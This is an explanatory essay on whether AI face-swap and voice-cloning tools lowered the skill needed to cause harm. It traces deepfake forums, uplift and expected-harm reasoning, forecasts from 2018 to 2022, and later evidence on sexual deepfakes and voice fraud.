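# Did AI Remove the Skill Barrier to Harm? The Record of Face Swaps and Voice Cloning

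## Face swaps, cloned voices and what a skill barrier is

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, the general term for AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video. The word comes from the username of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic clips in which software had put the faces of famous actresses on the performers' bodies. Other people soon had the method, and then an application that ran it for them. From 2018 on, lawyers, researchers and journalists predicted that unskilled people would use such tools to make convincing fakes of anyone, and that serious harm would follow. The outcome matters beyond deepfakes because people make a similar argument about AI's role in biological weapons and cyberattacks, that lack of skill has kept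 many would-be wrongdoers harmless and AI supplies that skill.

### The forum and its successor

Motherboard, Vice's technology section, found the clips in December 2017. Their maker had posted them in r/CelebFakes, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Members of that Reddit forum had for years shared Photoshopped pictures of celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies, so demand and an audience existed before the technique. Fans then opened their own forum, r/deepfakes. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates it to 2 November 2017, while *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) treats December as its first month.

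The user had built his program from open-source software, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018), and The Next Web (2018) judged that running it took enough technical work to keep most amateurs out. In January 2018 a second Reddit user released FakeApp, a desktop program that people only had to install and supply with pictures. The forum grew from about 15,000 members in late January to almost 90,000 when Reddit closed it on 7 February. *Reddit bans 'deepfakes' face-swap porn community* (Hern, 2018) linked the growth to the app. But press coverage was also heavy in those weeks, and one enthusiast later credited the media alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth the app caused.

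Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of ‘Deepfake’ celebrity porn videos* noted that people had reportedly downloaded FakeApp more than 100,000 times and that some were using it on classmates and former partners. "It's now available to everybody," the ethicist Deborah Johnson told Motherboard, in remarks repeated by Sophos News (2018). But having the program did not guarantee a good fake, and Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* recalls enthusiasts making their own clips "with varying success".

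Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter banned the clips shortly before Reddit did. Reddit's new rule covered "depictions that have been faked", but the company left up a smaller forum where people traded tips on FakeApp, as Hern reported. Eight days after the ban, a private site called MrDeepFakes went online, and both the pornography and the technical discussion moved there. The deepfake researcher Henry Ajder, speaking to CBS News, called it the "central node" of the abuse. By November 2023 it held 43,000 sexual deepfakes (sexual images or videos of real people, made with AI without their consent) depicting 3,800 people, according to a study cited in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). NPR reported that the site closed after a service provider cut it off.

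Timmerman and colleagues gathered 1,256 surviving threads from r/deepfakes and about 5,200 from the forum pages of MrDeepFakes, up to August 2021, and sorted them by topic. Technical help was the largest topic in both, making up 49.2% of threads on r/deepfakes and 42% on MrDeepFakes, where it also drew 60% of the comments. The people asking for help already had the software or could get it free, but still could not get the result they wanted on their own. Nearly 93% of those who posted on MrDeepFakes wrote ten posts or fewer. It is unclear from post counts alone whether they learned what they needed and left or gave up.

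The site also offered ways to avoid the learning. A face swap needs a large set of pictures of the target's face, which takes time to prepare, and members shared ready-made sets for 455 celebrities and other public figures. People with no skill could also pay someone else to make a fake. The researchers found about seven requests a month for paid fakes on r/deepfakes, compared with 70 threads in the paid-request section of MrDeepFakes in August 2021. The counts aren't fully comparable, because the Reddit archive is incomplete and the researchers labelled its threads by hand, but paid requests were clearly more common on MrDeepFakes.

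### What the tools do

A face swap replaces one person's face in a picture or video with another's and keeps the original movement and expression. In the 2017 version, the software learned the target's face from many pictures, then drew it over the performer's face in each frame, matching its angle and lighting.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made from recordings of them. The user types or speaks the words, and the software produces them in that person's voice.

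Neither tool produces a finished deception without human work. In 2020 two researchers at MIT, Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund, made a film of President Nixon delivering the speech his staff had prepared in case the 1969 moon landing failed. According to MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream*, they hired an actor for the base performance, used one company's software for Nixon's voice and another's for his face, and combined the two.

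### From tool to harm

A skill barrier is the knowledge and practice a person needs to cause a given harm. For a harmful fake, that knowledge covers several steps. The maker has to find a tool, gather pictures or recordings of the target, run the tool, edit the result (repair visible faults, match sound to picture, cut the clip), deliver it, and get the victim or audience to act, such as by sending money or changing a vote.

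A person can learn only some of this from written instructions. In their work on nuclear weapons, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguished explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. They defined explicit knowledge, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person gains by practice or from a teacher and that written instructions do not fully convey. In The Independent, they gave the example of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

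Finding a tool takes little more than a search. Gathering material also takes mostly explicit knowledge, but the difficulty depends on the target. Celebrities "have lots of images of themselves publicly so they're easy targets", the Motherboard reporter Samantha Cole told NPR (2018). Politicians do too, but a private person may have only a handful of photographs online and no recorded speech. Running the 2017 software took both explicit and tacit knowledge. A guide could list the settings but could not tell a beginner why a particular face had come out blurred, so users turned to forum threads for help. Finishing relies on a trained eye. Delivery takes some knowledge of platforms and of the victim. If it involves persuading someone, it also takes a confidence trickster's skill, which is much older than the software and which no face-swapping program provides.

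FakeApp was an early commodity tool, meaning a ready-made product that hides the technical work from its user. Such a tool lets strangers download one person's tacit knowledge, but only for the steps its maker built in. In FakeApp's case, that was chiefly running the face-swap code.

### Measuring the difference a tool makes

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with an AI tool than with the best means they had without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, likewise measure harmful uplift against the documents, search engines and ordinary software that people already have. Others use the term more loosely, so an uplift figure means little unless the comparison is stated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while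 OpenAI has used the word for one model's improvement over an earlier one.

Uplift can be stated as a difference or a ratio. If *p*₀ is the chance of success without the tool and *p*₁ the chance with it, the difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the ratio is *p*₁ / *p*₀. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 looks large as a ratio (tenfold) but small as a difference (less than a tenth of a percentage point). Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks. But if the person could not have succeeded at all without the tool, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. They treat that case as a warning sign that the tool has given someone an entirely new ability. The difference stays finite in that case and may still be small.

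The following example assigns invented numbers to the chain of steps. It combines running the tool and finishing the result into a single step, making the fake.

| Step | Chance without the AI tool | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tool | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gather material | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Make the fake | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Deliver it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Get someone to act | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Whole chain** | **3.6%** | **16.2%** |

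Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have, so multiplying the figures gives the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model cyberattacks the same way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The AI tool has turned the hardest step into one of the easiest and made the person 4.5 times as likely to succeed, but they still fail about five times out of six. Even a tool that made the fake every time would raise the overall chance of success only to 18%, because the other four steps can still fail.

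Two changes to the example alter its lesson considerably. In the first, the person could already have paid a stranger on a forum, with a 0.6 chance of getting a usable fake. Their best existing option without AI skills of their own then gives 10.8%, so the new tool's 16.2% is a 1.5-fold improvement instead of a 4.5-fold one. The improvement is smaller only because the person had better options to begin with.

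Now suppose the harm doesn't depend on persuading anyone, so the last step drops out. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when every viewer knows it is false, though one Reddit user, in a comment DW collected, asked what the problem was with the banned videos if they were clearly fake. Delivery may take only an upload, so give it a 0.9 probability of success. The easier tool then raises the overall chance of success from 13% to 58%. The ratio is still 4.5, but a person who used to fail most of the time now succeeds more often than not. An easier tool should therefore show its effect sooner in harms with few steps than in fraud or political deception, where somebody has to believe the fake and act on it.

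Multiplying the chances of each step is also a simplification. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores correlation between steps and gives skilled and unskilled attackers the same chances at each one. Real people are likely to be strong or weak at several steps together, so the novices a tool helps most with making a fake may also have the poorest chances at delivery and persuasion. A failed fake often takes only an evening, so its maker can try again. Over ten independent tries, a 16.2% chance of success per try gives an 83% chance of at least one success, while a 3.6% chance per try gives 31%.

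### Expected harm

Repetition is why the chance of success cannot stand alone as a measure of danger. Anterola and colleagues take expected harm as the basic quantity:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

AI can change each factor separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the first factor into the number of people who try and how often each tries. In its terms, efficacy uplift is a higher chance of success, volume uplift is more attempts, and target uplift is the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. The paper uses these terms for cyberattacks, but they also apply to fakes.

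At the original success rate of 3.6%, 1,000 attempts a year produce 36 successes. The tool in the table raises that to 162. A different tool might leave the success rate unchanged but make each attempt take so little effort that people make 10,000 a year. That would produce 360 successes, more than twice as many as the first tool, even though nobody has become better at the task. A tool that did both would produce 1,620. The harm per success can also rise if fakes reach people who have no means of answering them, or fall if audiences learn to doubt what they see and hear.

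Most experiments on uplift measure only the middle factor. Researchers give volunteers a task, let half of them use an AI model, and compare how many in each group finish. The volunteers try because the researchers asked them to, so these experiments don't measure how many people would try on their own once the task became easy.

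## What forecasters predicted from 2018 to 2022

The people who warned about deepfakes in 2018 had little misuse to measure, so they reasoned from how earlier technologies had spread and from the first weeks of FakeApp. Many of them predicted that anyone would soon be able to make a fake, that fakes would fool people, that a great many people would try to make them, and that politics would suffer as a result. Sceptics usually accepted some of these predictions and disputed the rest, so there is no single "deepfake prediction" to check.

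### Why lawyers and researchers expected rapid spread

The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) made the fullest early argument in a draft of *Deep Fakes* dated 14 July. They expected the technology to pass "into the hands of both sophisticated and unsophisticated actors".

*Deep Fakes* took from an earlier book, *The Future of Violence* by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, the argument that technologies tend to spread unless they depend on a scarce input that somebody can control. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to get, but a deepfake needs only knowledge, and the academics and companies who hold it often want to publish it. *Deep Fakes* predicted that as research and services multiplied, other people would build user-friendly tools and distribute them, as they had with Photoshop and with malware sold on the dark web. It concluded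 that the ability to make deepfakes was "sure to diffuse rapidly no matter what efforts are made to safeguard it".

This reasoning fits explicit knowledge better than tacit knowledge, as one of the article's own examples shows. A New York Times reporter followed FakeApp's steps with 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a video that Chesney and Citron called "semi-realistic". He then enlisted someone with experience of blending faces and footage, and got a realistic video of himself as the television host Jimmy Kimmel. Chesney and Citron read the episode as a sign of better tools to come. It also shows that, even with the best-known commodity tool, a beginner in 2018 turned to a skilled helper to get a good result.

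The article lists many harms without ranking them, including blackmail, career sabotage and a false recording of a candidate released the day before an election. It also describes a "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know about deepfakes, a liar can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Chesney and Citron knew that pornographers had adopted the technology first, but they expected it to "migrate far beyond the pornography context". The only timing they gave was "sooner rather than later".

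Five months earlier, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had made a broader argument about AI and crime, war and politics. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, before the Reddit clips existed, and covered technologies that were already available or plausible within five years. The report argued that an AI system that does a task cheaply, and that people can copy, should increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, how often they can do it, and the range of targets worth attacking. It added that automation can keep attackers anonymous and psychologically distant from their victims, so people who were already capable of an attack may become more willing to carry one out.

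Brundage and colleagues noted that most people cannot imitate another person's voice realistically, but that companies were already selling software that could learn to. They saw "no obvious reason" why its output could not become indistinguishable from a real recording, unless special authentication measures were built. They also imagined fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. None of their digital or political scenarios involved sexual images, although Motherboard had reported on the Reddit clips two months earlier.

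### Predictions with a date

Journalists were quicker to describe easy access as a fact. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018), published on 30 January, reported that an app was helping "tens of thousands" of people make such videos, including videos of "everyday people". That figure was roughly the Reddit forum's membership at the time, not a count of people who had finished a video. Sophos News quoted Deborah Johnson as adding "or will be" to her remark about availability to everybody, which makes it an undated forecast rather than a statement about January 2018.

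Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a co-author of the *Malicious Use* report, did give Motherboard a time estimate that January. According to a June 2019 account in Diplomatic Courier, he thought that people could still tell the 2017 clips were fake if they looked closely, and that production would be more advanced within "a year or two". The reporter, Samantha Cole, said that this estimate had not lasted two months. The evidence in Diplomatic Courier's account was that similar videos were soon appearing all over Reddit. This showed that more people were making fakes, but Eckersley's estimate was about their quality. The account also mistakes FakeApp, a desktop program, for a smartphone application, so the exact terms of his estimate are uncertain.

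The boldest dated forecast came from Katja Bego, a data scientist at the British innovation foundation Nesta, who predicted that a malicious deepfake would spark a geopolitical incident in 2019. In the body of her article, she predicted only that someone would release a highly authentic-looking fake video within twelve months that "could cause substantial damage" to relations between countries. That prediction is easier to fulfil, because almost any convincing fake of a head of state could cause damage, whether or not an incident followed. Bego also wrote that a maker would need a consumer-grade computer "and some tech skills", a condition that many headlines dropped.

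*Fake video is a big problem*, an article in the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*, predicted that 2019 would be "the year that you can no longer believe your eyes", because off-the-shelf programs would soon let anyone make convincing forgeries. Mark Nunnikhoven of the security firm Trend Micro said that work that had taken 400 hours would take 40, and that four hours was not far off. The article also said that by the federal election that October, it would be possible to make fake videos of candidates saying anything at all. This claim is weaker than it looks, because the article's own example, a 2018 video in which the filmmaker Jordan Peele voiced a fake Barack Obama, had already shown that such videos were possible with cheap software. The article noted that the video worked only because Peele could do a good Obama impression, so a forecast that anyone could make one by October would have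 been much harder to meet.

Many people also predicted that deepfake videos would play a leading role in the American elections of 2020, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted during the campaign.

Others put the sexual abuse of private people first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) warned in its headline that "Everybody is a potential target" and reported that people making the videos were taking photographs of everyday women from the web. Government reports tended to treat sexual abuse as the current harm and political damage as a future risk. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2020), from GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, said deepfakes "could influence elections and erode trust" but had so far mainly been used to make sexual images without consent.

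### Doubts about quality, and about the need for it

By autumn 2019, some official and academic writers had begun to question how good the fakes were. That September, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published *Snapshot Paper* (2019), which found that high-quality deepfakes still required specialist skills and professional software. It cited the developer Alan Zucconi, who said that programs like FakeApp were easy to use but tended to produce low-quality footage. The paper predicted that these barriers would fall if the technology kept developing, but gave no date.

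The Centre still accepted that crude fakes did harm, and gave sexual deepfakes as its example. It doubted whether unskilled people could make convincing fakes.

The research institute Data & Society published a different objection the same month. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, Paris and Donovan traced decades of audiovisual manipulation and concluded that successful deception had never necessarily required advanced technology. They coined the term "cheap fake" for a misleading clip made with ordinary software or none, for example by slowing footage down, hiring a lookalike or relabelling one event as another. Their summary describes deepfakes as the "least publicly accessible means of creating deceptive media". They expected the damage to fall on people with the least power to dispute a false record, among them women, people of colour and LGBT people.

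If they were right, AI should add little to political deception even where the fakes are excellent, because propagandists' existing methods already work. The argument is much weaker for harms that are hard to cause with cheap fakes. Slowing down a clip can make a politician sound drunk, but it can't put a classmate into a pornographic film. With practice, someone could do something similar with still pictures in Photoshop.

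### Hwang's argument from detection

Tim Hwang, who had earlier led Google's public policy work on AI, accepted almost all of the forecast of easy access but disagreed about what would follow. In *Deepfakes*, a paper for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, Hwang (2020) expected apps to let laypeople make simple fakes quickly and "without any technical knowledge". Reddit's ban and the removal of FakeApp had not stopped this, because open-source successors had replaced FakeApp.

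The argument starts from the fact that detectors, which are usually machine-learning models trained on real and synthetic media, work best on fakes from generators whose output they were trained on. A popular app puts many examples of its output online for researchers to use as training data. The most widely used tools should therefore be the easiest to detect, and platforms can find and remove what they produce. A well-funded group could build its own generator and release nothing from it until a crucial moment, such as the week before a vote. Investigators would then have to examine the fake by hand while it spread.

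Hwang argued again in a July 2020 paper for CSET that crude fakes would become easier to make but could be "kept largely at bay", while tailored fakes by technically sophisticated actors would be the greater threat over time. Even those actors had to avoid being identified, spend time training a model and find enough footage of the target. The earlier paper adds that someone still had to write a believable script and decide where the politician would appear and with whom. Hwang called the threat "somewhat narrower" than the usual portrayal, and worried that it distracted from the reasons people believe and share false stories.

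The argument about crude fakes depends on three conditions. Someone has to scan the channel that carries the fake, the channel's owner has to be willing to remove it, and the harm has to depend on viewers believing it is real. Propaganda on a large social network can meet all three conditions, but a sexual deepfake on a site that exists to host them meets none. Hwang was writing about disinformation and did not claim that the argument applied more widely. Readers who applied "largely at bay" to deepfakes in general went further than the argument allows.

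Keir Giles, a Russia specialist, was sceptical for another reason. He called deepfakes the "dog that never barked" and thought the public had heard too much about them to be fooled. According to Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply to both men, Hwang also expected platforms to leave deepfakes "relegated to sites with too few users" to matter much. A small audience limits the effect of propaganda, but it protects a person less when it is made up of their colleagues or schoolmates.

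### What a criminal would choose

In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (2020), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether criminals who could use deepfakes would bother to, a question most earlier forecasts had skipped. He had heard from more than thirty experts at a roundtable that February, but they disagreed sharply and had only a handful of documented cases to draw on. He therefore worked through ten scenarios and compared each with the methods criminals already used, which is close to the strict sense of uplift.

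His answers varied with the crime:

- In payment fraud, criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier to get money transferred. American businesses reported losing more than $1.7 billion this way in 2019. Bateman thought a cloned voice could make the phone calls more convincing and in some cases remove the need to hack an email account. A live video call with a swapped face was a more ambitious possibility.
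- Scammers who pretend to be a relative in trouble could gain from voice clones if they researched each family first. For callers who try thousands of older people at random, deepfakes would be "neither feasible nor profitable".
- Blackmailers could in principle turn social media photographs into fake sexual images automatically, and would probably get more from each victim. He still thought a major shift to deepfakes unlikely, because ordinary bluffing paid well and took little technical skill.

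Bateman expected technically capable criminals with tailored schemes to adopt deepfakes first and many others to stay with simpler tricks. He predicted serious harm to some people and companies, but no threat to the stability of healthy financial markets. He also distinguished fakes released to the public from those sent to one target by phone, text or email. Hwang's detectors would be least useful against the second kind, because hardly anyone monitors those channels.

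Bateman also observed that a persuasive criminal can impersonate someone without software, while a less charismatic but more technical one might prefer to use a voice clone. The tool supplies a social skill but requires a technical one, which complicates the idea of a single skill barrier. It would therefore help different people from those who had been good at fraud before. How many it would help depends on how much technical skill it requires, and Bateman was judging the tools of 2020. At that time, a criminal typed the cloned voice's words during the call, and one leading seller said it needed five minutes of recorded speech to make a convincing copy. By the same cost-benefit reasoning, easier tools would tempt more of the criminals he expected to hold back.

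### The view in mid-2022

In July 2022, four years after the first warnings, Todd Helmus of the American research organisation RAND wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* that well-crafted deepfakes still "require high-end computing resources, time, money, and skill". His main example was a series of TikTok videos from 2021 that appeared to show Tom Cruise. Their makers trained the model for two months on many hours of footage, using two processors that cost more than $5,795 each. They then checked the result frame by frame. They also had a talented actor who could move like Cruise.

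High-quality video was therefore out of reach for amateurs, "at least for now". Helmus wrote that the day would come when a person could make a highly realistic deepfake with only a smartphone app.

The primer is weaker support for the sceptics than it first appears, partly because Helmus cites Hwang for each of the main limits on misuse, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They also disagree about detection, where Helmus judged the contest to be "decidedly in favor of those creating the deepfake content". In a competition that Facebook ran, detectors reached 82% accuracy on a public set of deepfakes but only 65% on examples that the entrants had not seen. The Tom Cruise videos show what the best fakes require, but harmful fakes can be easier to make. The same primer describes a website that turned uploaded photographs, mostly of women, into fake nudes, and users only had to supply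 a picture.

Matthew Stamm, who researches the detection of fake media at Drexel University, agreed that excellent deepfakes were not easy or cheap to make. He told Nextgov in *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* that he wasn't sure how much this mattered, because people readily believe what confirms their views.

### Five claims that can be tested

*Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020) reported that most commentators concentrated on two concerns, that deepfake technology was becoming easier to get and that the threat from its criminal use was becoming more tangible. The first does not guarantee the second. Each contains more than one claim, and five of these claims can be checked separately.

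1. Access: a person without training can make a deepfake of someone they choose, using tools that are open to anyone. Trials in which beginners try and fail would count against this.
2. Quality: people who don't already know that the clip is fake take it for real. The answer may differ between a phone call, a short clip on a small screen and a video that journalists examine.
3. Spread: many people misuse the tools. The right count is of people, since one person can make thousands of files.
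4. Kind of harm: a particular harm leads, whether sexual abuse, fraud or political deception. The ranking can change with the measure, because money lost favours fraud and the number of victims may not.
5. Timing: the change arrives by a stated date.

The table sorts the main forecasts by these claims.

| Source | Access | Quality | Spread | Leading harm | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley, in Diplomatic Courier | Left out | Asserted | Left out | Left out | "A year or two" from January 2018 |
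| Brundage and colleagues | Asserted for AI attacks in general | Possible, for voices | Asserted | Impersonation and political deception; sexual images left out | Plausible within five years |
| Chesney and Citron | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Many, unranked | "Sooner rather than later" |
| Bego | Asserted, given "some tech skills" | Asserted | Possible | Diplomatic crisis | During 2019 |
| Maclean's | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Loss of trust in recordings, including in politics | During 2019 |
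| *Snapshot Paper* | Asserted for crude fakes | Denied for now, except for specialists | Left out | Sexual already, political possible | None |
| Paris and Donovan | Denied in 2019 | Left out, as deception doesn't need it | Left out | Harm to groups with little power | None |
| Hwang | Asserted for simple fakes | Asserted mainly for tailored fakes | Asserted, with limited effect | Political deception | None |
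| Bateman | Asserted for the technically capable | Asserted, but uneven | Denied for many criminals | Fraud and extortion (finance only) | None |
| Helmus | Denied for good fakes | Asserted for skilled makers | Expected later | Political; sexual harm already real | None |

Forecasters disagreed about access less than it appears, because those who asserted it often meant the ability to make any recognisable fake, while those who denied it usually meant the ability to make a good one. Their claims about spread were the least developed. Bego imagined "millions of fake videos", but none of the ten sources in the table predicted how many people would make them.

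### Predictions too vague to fail

Several of the best-known warnings could not have turned out wrong, because they set no deadline ("the day will come", "sooner rather than later") or said only that something "could" happen, as GAO did about elections. Chesney and Citron did risk being wrong when they predicted that the technology would spread whatever anyone did to safeguard it. They would have been mistaken if controls had kept the tools in a few hands for years.

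Brundage and colleagues offered their scenarios as illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and described the attacks to expect "if adequate defenses are not developed". That condition makes sense in a warning meant to get governments and companies to act, but it makes the record hard to score. They could have credited the defences if no wave of forgeries came, or called them inadequate if one did.

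The sceptics were no more exact. Hwang did not say what share of crude fakes detectors would have to catch, or on which sites, to keep them "largely at bay". The *Snapshot Paper* and Helmus's primer both said the barrier held "for now", which could mean for a month or for twenty years. Bateman gave no dates either, but the comparisons between deepfakes and older methods can be proved wrong one crime at a time. If scammers started using voice clones for indiscriminate calls to older people, for example, Bateman's judgement about that crime would no longer hold.

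## Three answers to whether the predictions came true

By 2026, informed people had drawn three conclusions from the same record. Many researchers who study sexual deepfakes thought the warnings had come true, because the tools became easy to use and abuse followed. Sceptics, from Keir Giles in 2019 to the machine-learning researcher Shaina Raza in 2026, argued that the threat people had prepared for never arrived. Others suggested that expertise had moved into products, paid services and a small group of skilled makers, so people could cause harm without learning to make a fake.

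### Easier tools, more abuse

One answer is that the predictions came true. Making a sexual deepfake used to take skill, many pictures of the target and hours of work. New tools removed those requirements, and abuse then grew and reached private people as well as celebrities. On this view, Chesney and Citron were right that people would build user-friendly tools and that harm would follow.

*My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, supports the claim about earlier methods. Abusers once relied on Photoshop and their own labour, while nudify services work from an ordinary photograph in seconds, which changed who could take part. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trace a longer history from darkroom composites through Photoshop to generative AI. They think generative AI turned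 a "niche or labor-intensive practice" into a widely accessible one.

The best evidence about the new tools comes from Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They went through 20 nudify websites in July 2024, recording each step from the home page to deleting an account. They concluded that users needed no technical skill and no experience editing photographs. They compared the sites to malware-as-a-service, in which programmers rent out attack software to people who could not write it. Half of the sites offered to show the person in the photograph in a sexual act, and five let their highest-paying customers connect other software to the service. For ethical reasons the researchers uploaded no photographs, so they documented what the sites advertised and how little users had to do, but not how good the images were.

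It is harder to show that access caused the growth in abuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three forums around spring 2025. That spring, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing sexual deepfakes, and a major site, MrDeepFakes, closed a week later. They used other pornographic sections of each forum to estimate how much people would have posted without these events. On all three forums, posting in a section used for sexual deepfakes rose above that estimate. This is good evidence that demand persisted despite the new law and the site's closure. But the study did not measure how easy the tools were to use, and its statement about accessibility relies on earlier research.

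*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) comes closer to testing the argument. Within months of the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, communities had formed to make sexual images of people without their consent. The timing fits the argument, but publicity about AI images was also growing in those months, as it was when FakeApp appeared.

A change in victims would also suggest that the tools had become easier to use. Making an adapter, a small file that teaches an image model one person's likeness, takes about 20 clear photographs. A classmate may not have as many online as a celebrity does, but newer tools need only one. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the requests on one anonymous forum concerned people who were not celebrities, and treats this as a shift from earlier findings. But much of the earlier work studied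 MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets, so some of the difference comes from the sites' rules.

### The dog that never barked

Giles made his fullest argument before he used his famous phrase, in *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns* (Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa, 2019). They reasoned that propagandists had been able to fake video for some time but had not done so when the public was least prepared, so something other than a lack of means must have held them back. A story can go viral without being credible or including video. A doctored clip is also risky, because people can compare it with the original, and a successful debunking discredits the accounts that spread it. Simple edits, such as a clip that made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk, worked just as well.

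The weakest part of this argument is its evidence that the means to fake video already existed. Giles and colleagues quote a remark from early 2017 that computer-generated imagery for faking video was "mature and affordable". That remark describes film effects, which required professionals. The Reddit face swaps did not appear until later that year. The restraint of 2017 therefore suggests that governments able to hire effects artists saw little use in fake video, but it is much weaker evidence about unskilled people, who had no such option. The paper is also about influence campaigns, and it does not dismiss other harms. It names pornography as originally the fastest-growing use of deepfake video and calls the faking of executives' voices "an immediate challenge, not a future problem".

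Giles used the Sherlock Holmes line at a NATO online panel in May 2020. According to GBH's *Why fake video audio may not be as powerful in spreading disinformation* (2020), he thought deepfakes had "already passed the stage at which they would have been most effective", because years of warnings had made them less shocking. Hwang, on the same panel, said that a miscaptioned photograph or a meme served the same purpose more cheaply. He put the cost of a very realistic video at around $10,000. Governments could easily afford that, which fits the view that money and skill were not what stopped them. Both men expected deepfakes to become cheaper and perhaps simple enough to make with a phone app.

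Chesney, Citron and the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid replied within days in *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, on the national security law site Lawfare. They wrote that deepfakes had been "barking", but mostly at women, where many people did not see it. Their example was Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and human rights activist. In April 2018 a sexual deepfake of her spread widely, strangers sent her death and rape threats and posted her home address, and she stopped writing for months. Her case is hard to classify as only sexual or only political harm, because the video silenced a political voice without needing to persuade anyone about policy.

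They also disputed Hwang's confidence in detection and platform bans. A post does most of its damage within hours, and in that time a platform has to find the fake and then decide whether it breaks a rule.

Their argument about realism is weaker. The Pelosi clip spread widely even after the Washington Post had exposed it, and they inferred that a more believable fake would do wider and deeper harm. But people who shared the clip after it was debunked may have done so for reasons other than believability. If so, a more believable fake would help a propagandist little, as Giles and Hwang thought.

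In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) argued that deepfakes are not harmless but are poorly suited to making political falsehoods believable. Sorell called their power to do major harm in democracies with sophisticated news media "highly conditional", and gave the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election as an example of a falsehood that was widely believed without the need for a deepfake.

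Even if political deepfakes were rare, the skill needed to make them might still have been part of the reason. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) lists explanations others have offered, including weak models, the restrictions companies build into them, difficulty reaching an audience, and a public already saturated with misinformation. Saturation supports Giles, while weak models would support his critics, because better tools could then remove what had been holding deceivers back. According to the paper, a fake also has to fit what its audience already finds plausible. This helps explain why campaigns largely kept deepfakes for short, uncertain periods such as the media blackout before a vote.

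### Raza's comparison of research and harm

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) provided the first large count in support of the sceptical case. Raza argues that since 2017 researchers have built detectors mainly for face-swapped or lip-synced videos of public figures. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024, the year the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. The harm was concentrated in sexual deepfakes, often made by the victim's peers, and in voice fraud.

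To measure research effort, Raza ran 40 keyword searches in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, and got 13,159 records. Raza cut these to 3,124 by removing duplicates and papers dated 2026 and by filtering for relevance, publication type and citations. Raza then kept only papers from major machine-learning, computer-vision, signal-processing and multimedia venues and preprints with at least five citations, which left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025.

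A program sorted the 438 papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts. Each keyword had a weight from one to four, and the program put each paper in the category with the highest total. Surveys, work on watermarks and other papers without a named threat made up 49 of them. The remaining 389 divided as follows.

| Threat the paper addresses | Papers | Share of the 389 |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps and talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
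| Voice clones and other synthetic speech | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual deepfakes of private people | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes passed around in messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes in live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Raza's evidence of harm comes from FBI complaint reports, the Internet Watch Foundation's monitoring of AI-made child sexual abuse material, the AI Incident Database, surveys of victims, and well-documented individual cases. Raza did not combine these into a total and claims only that they show where harm is concentrated.

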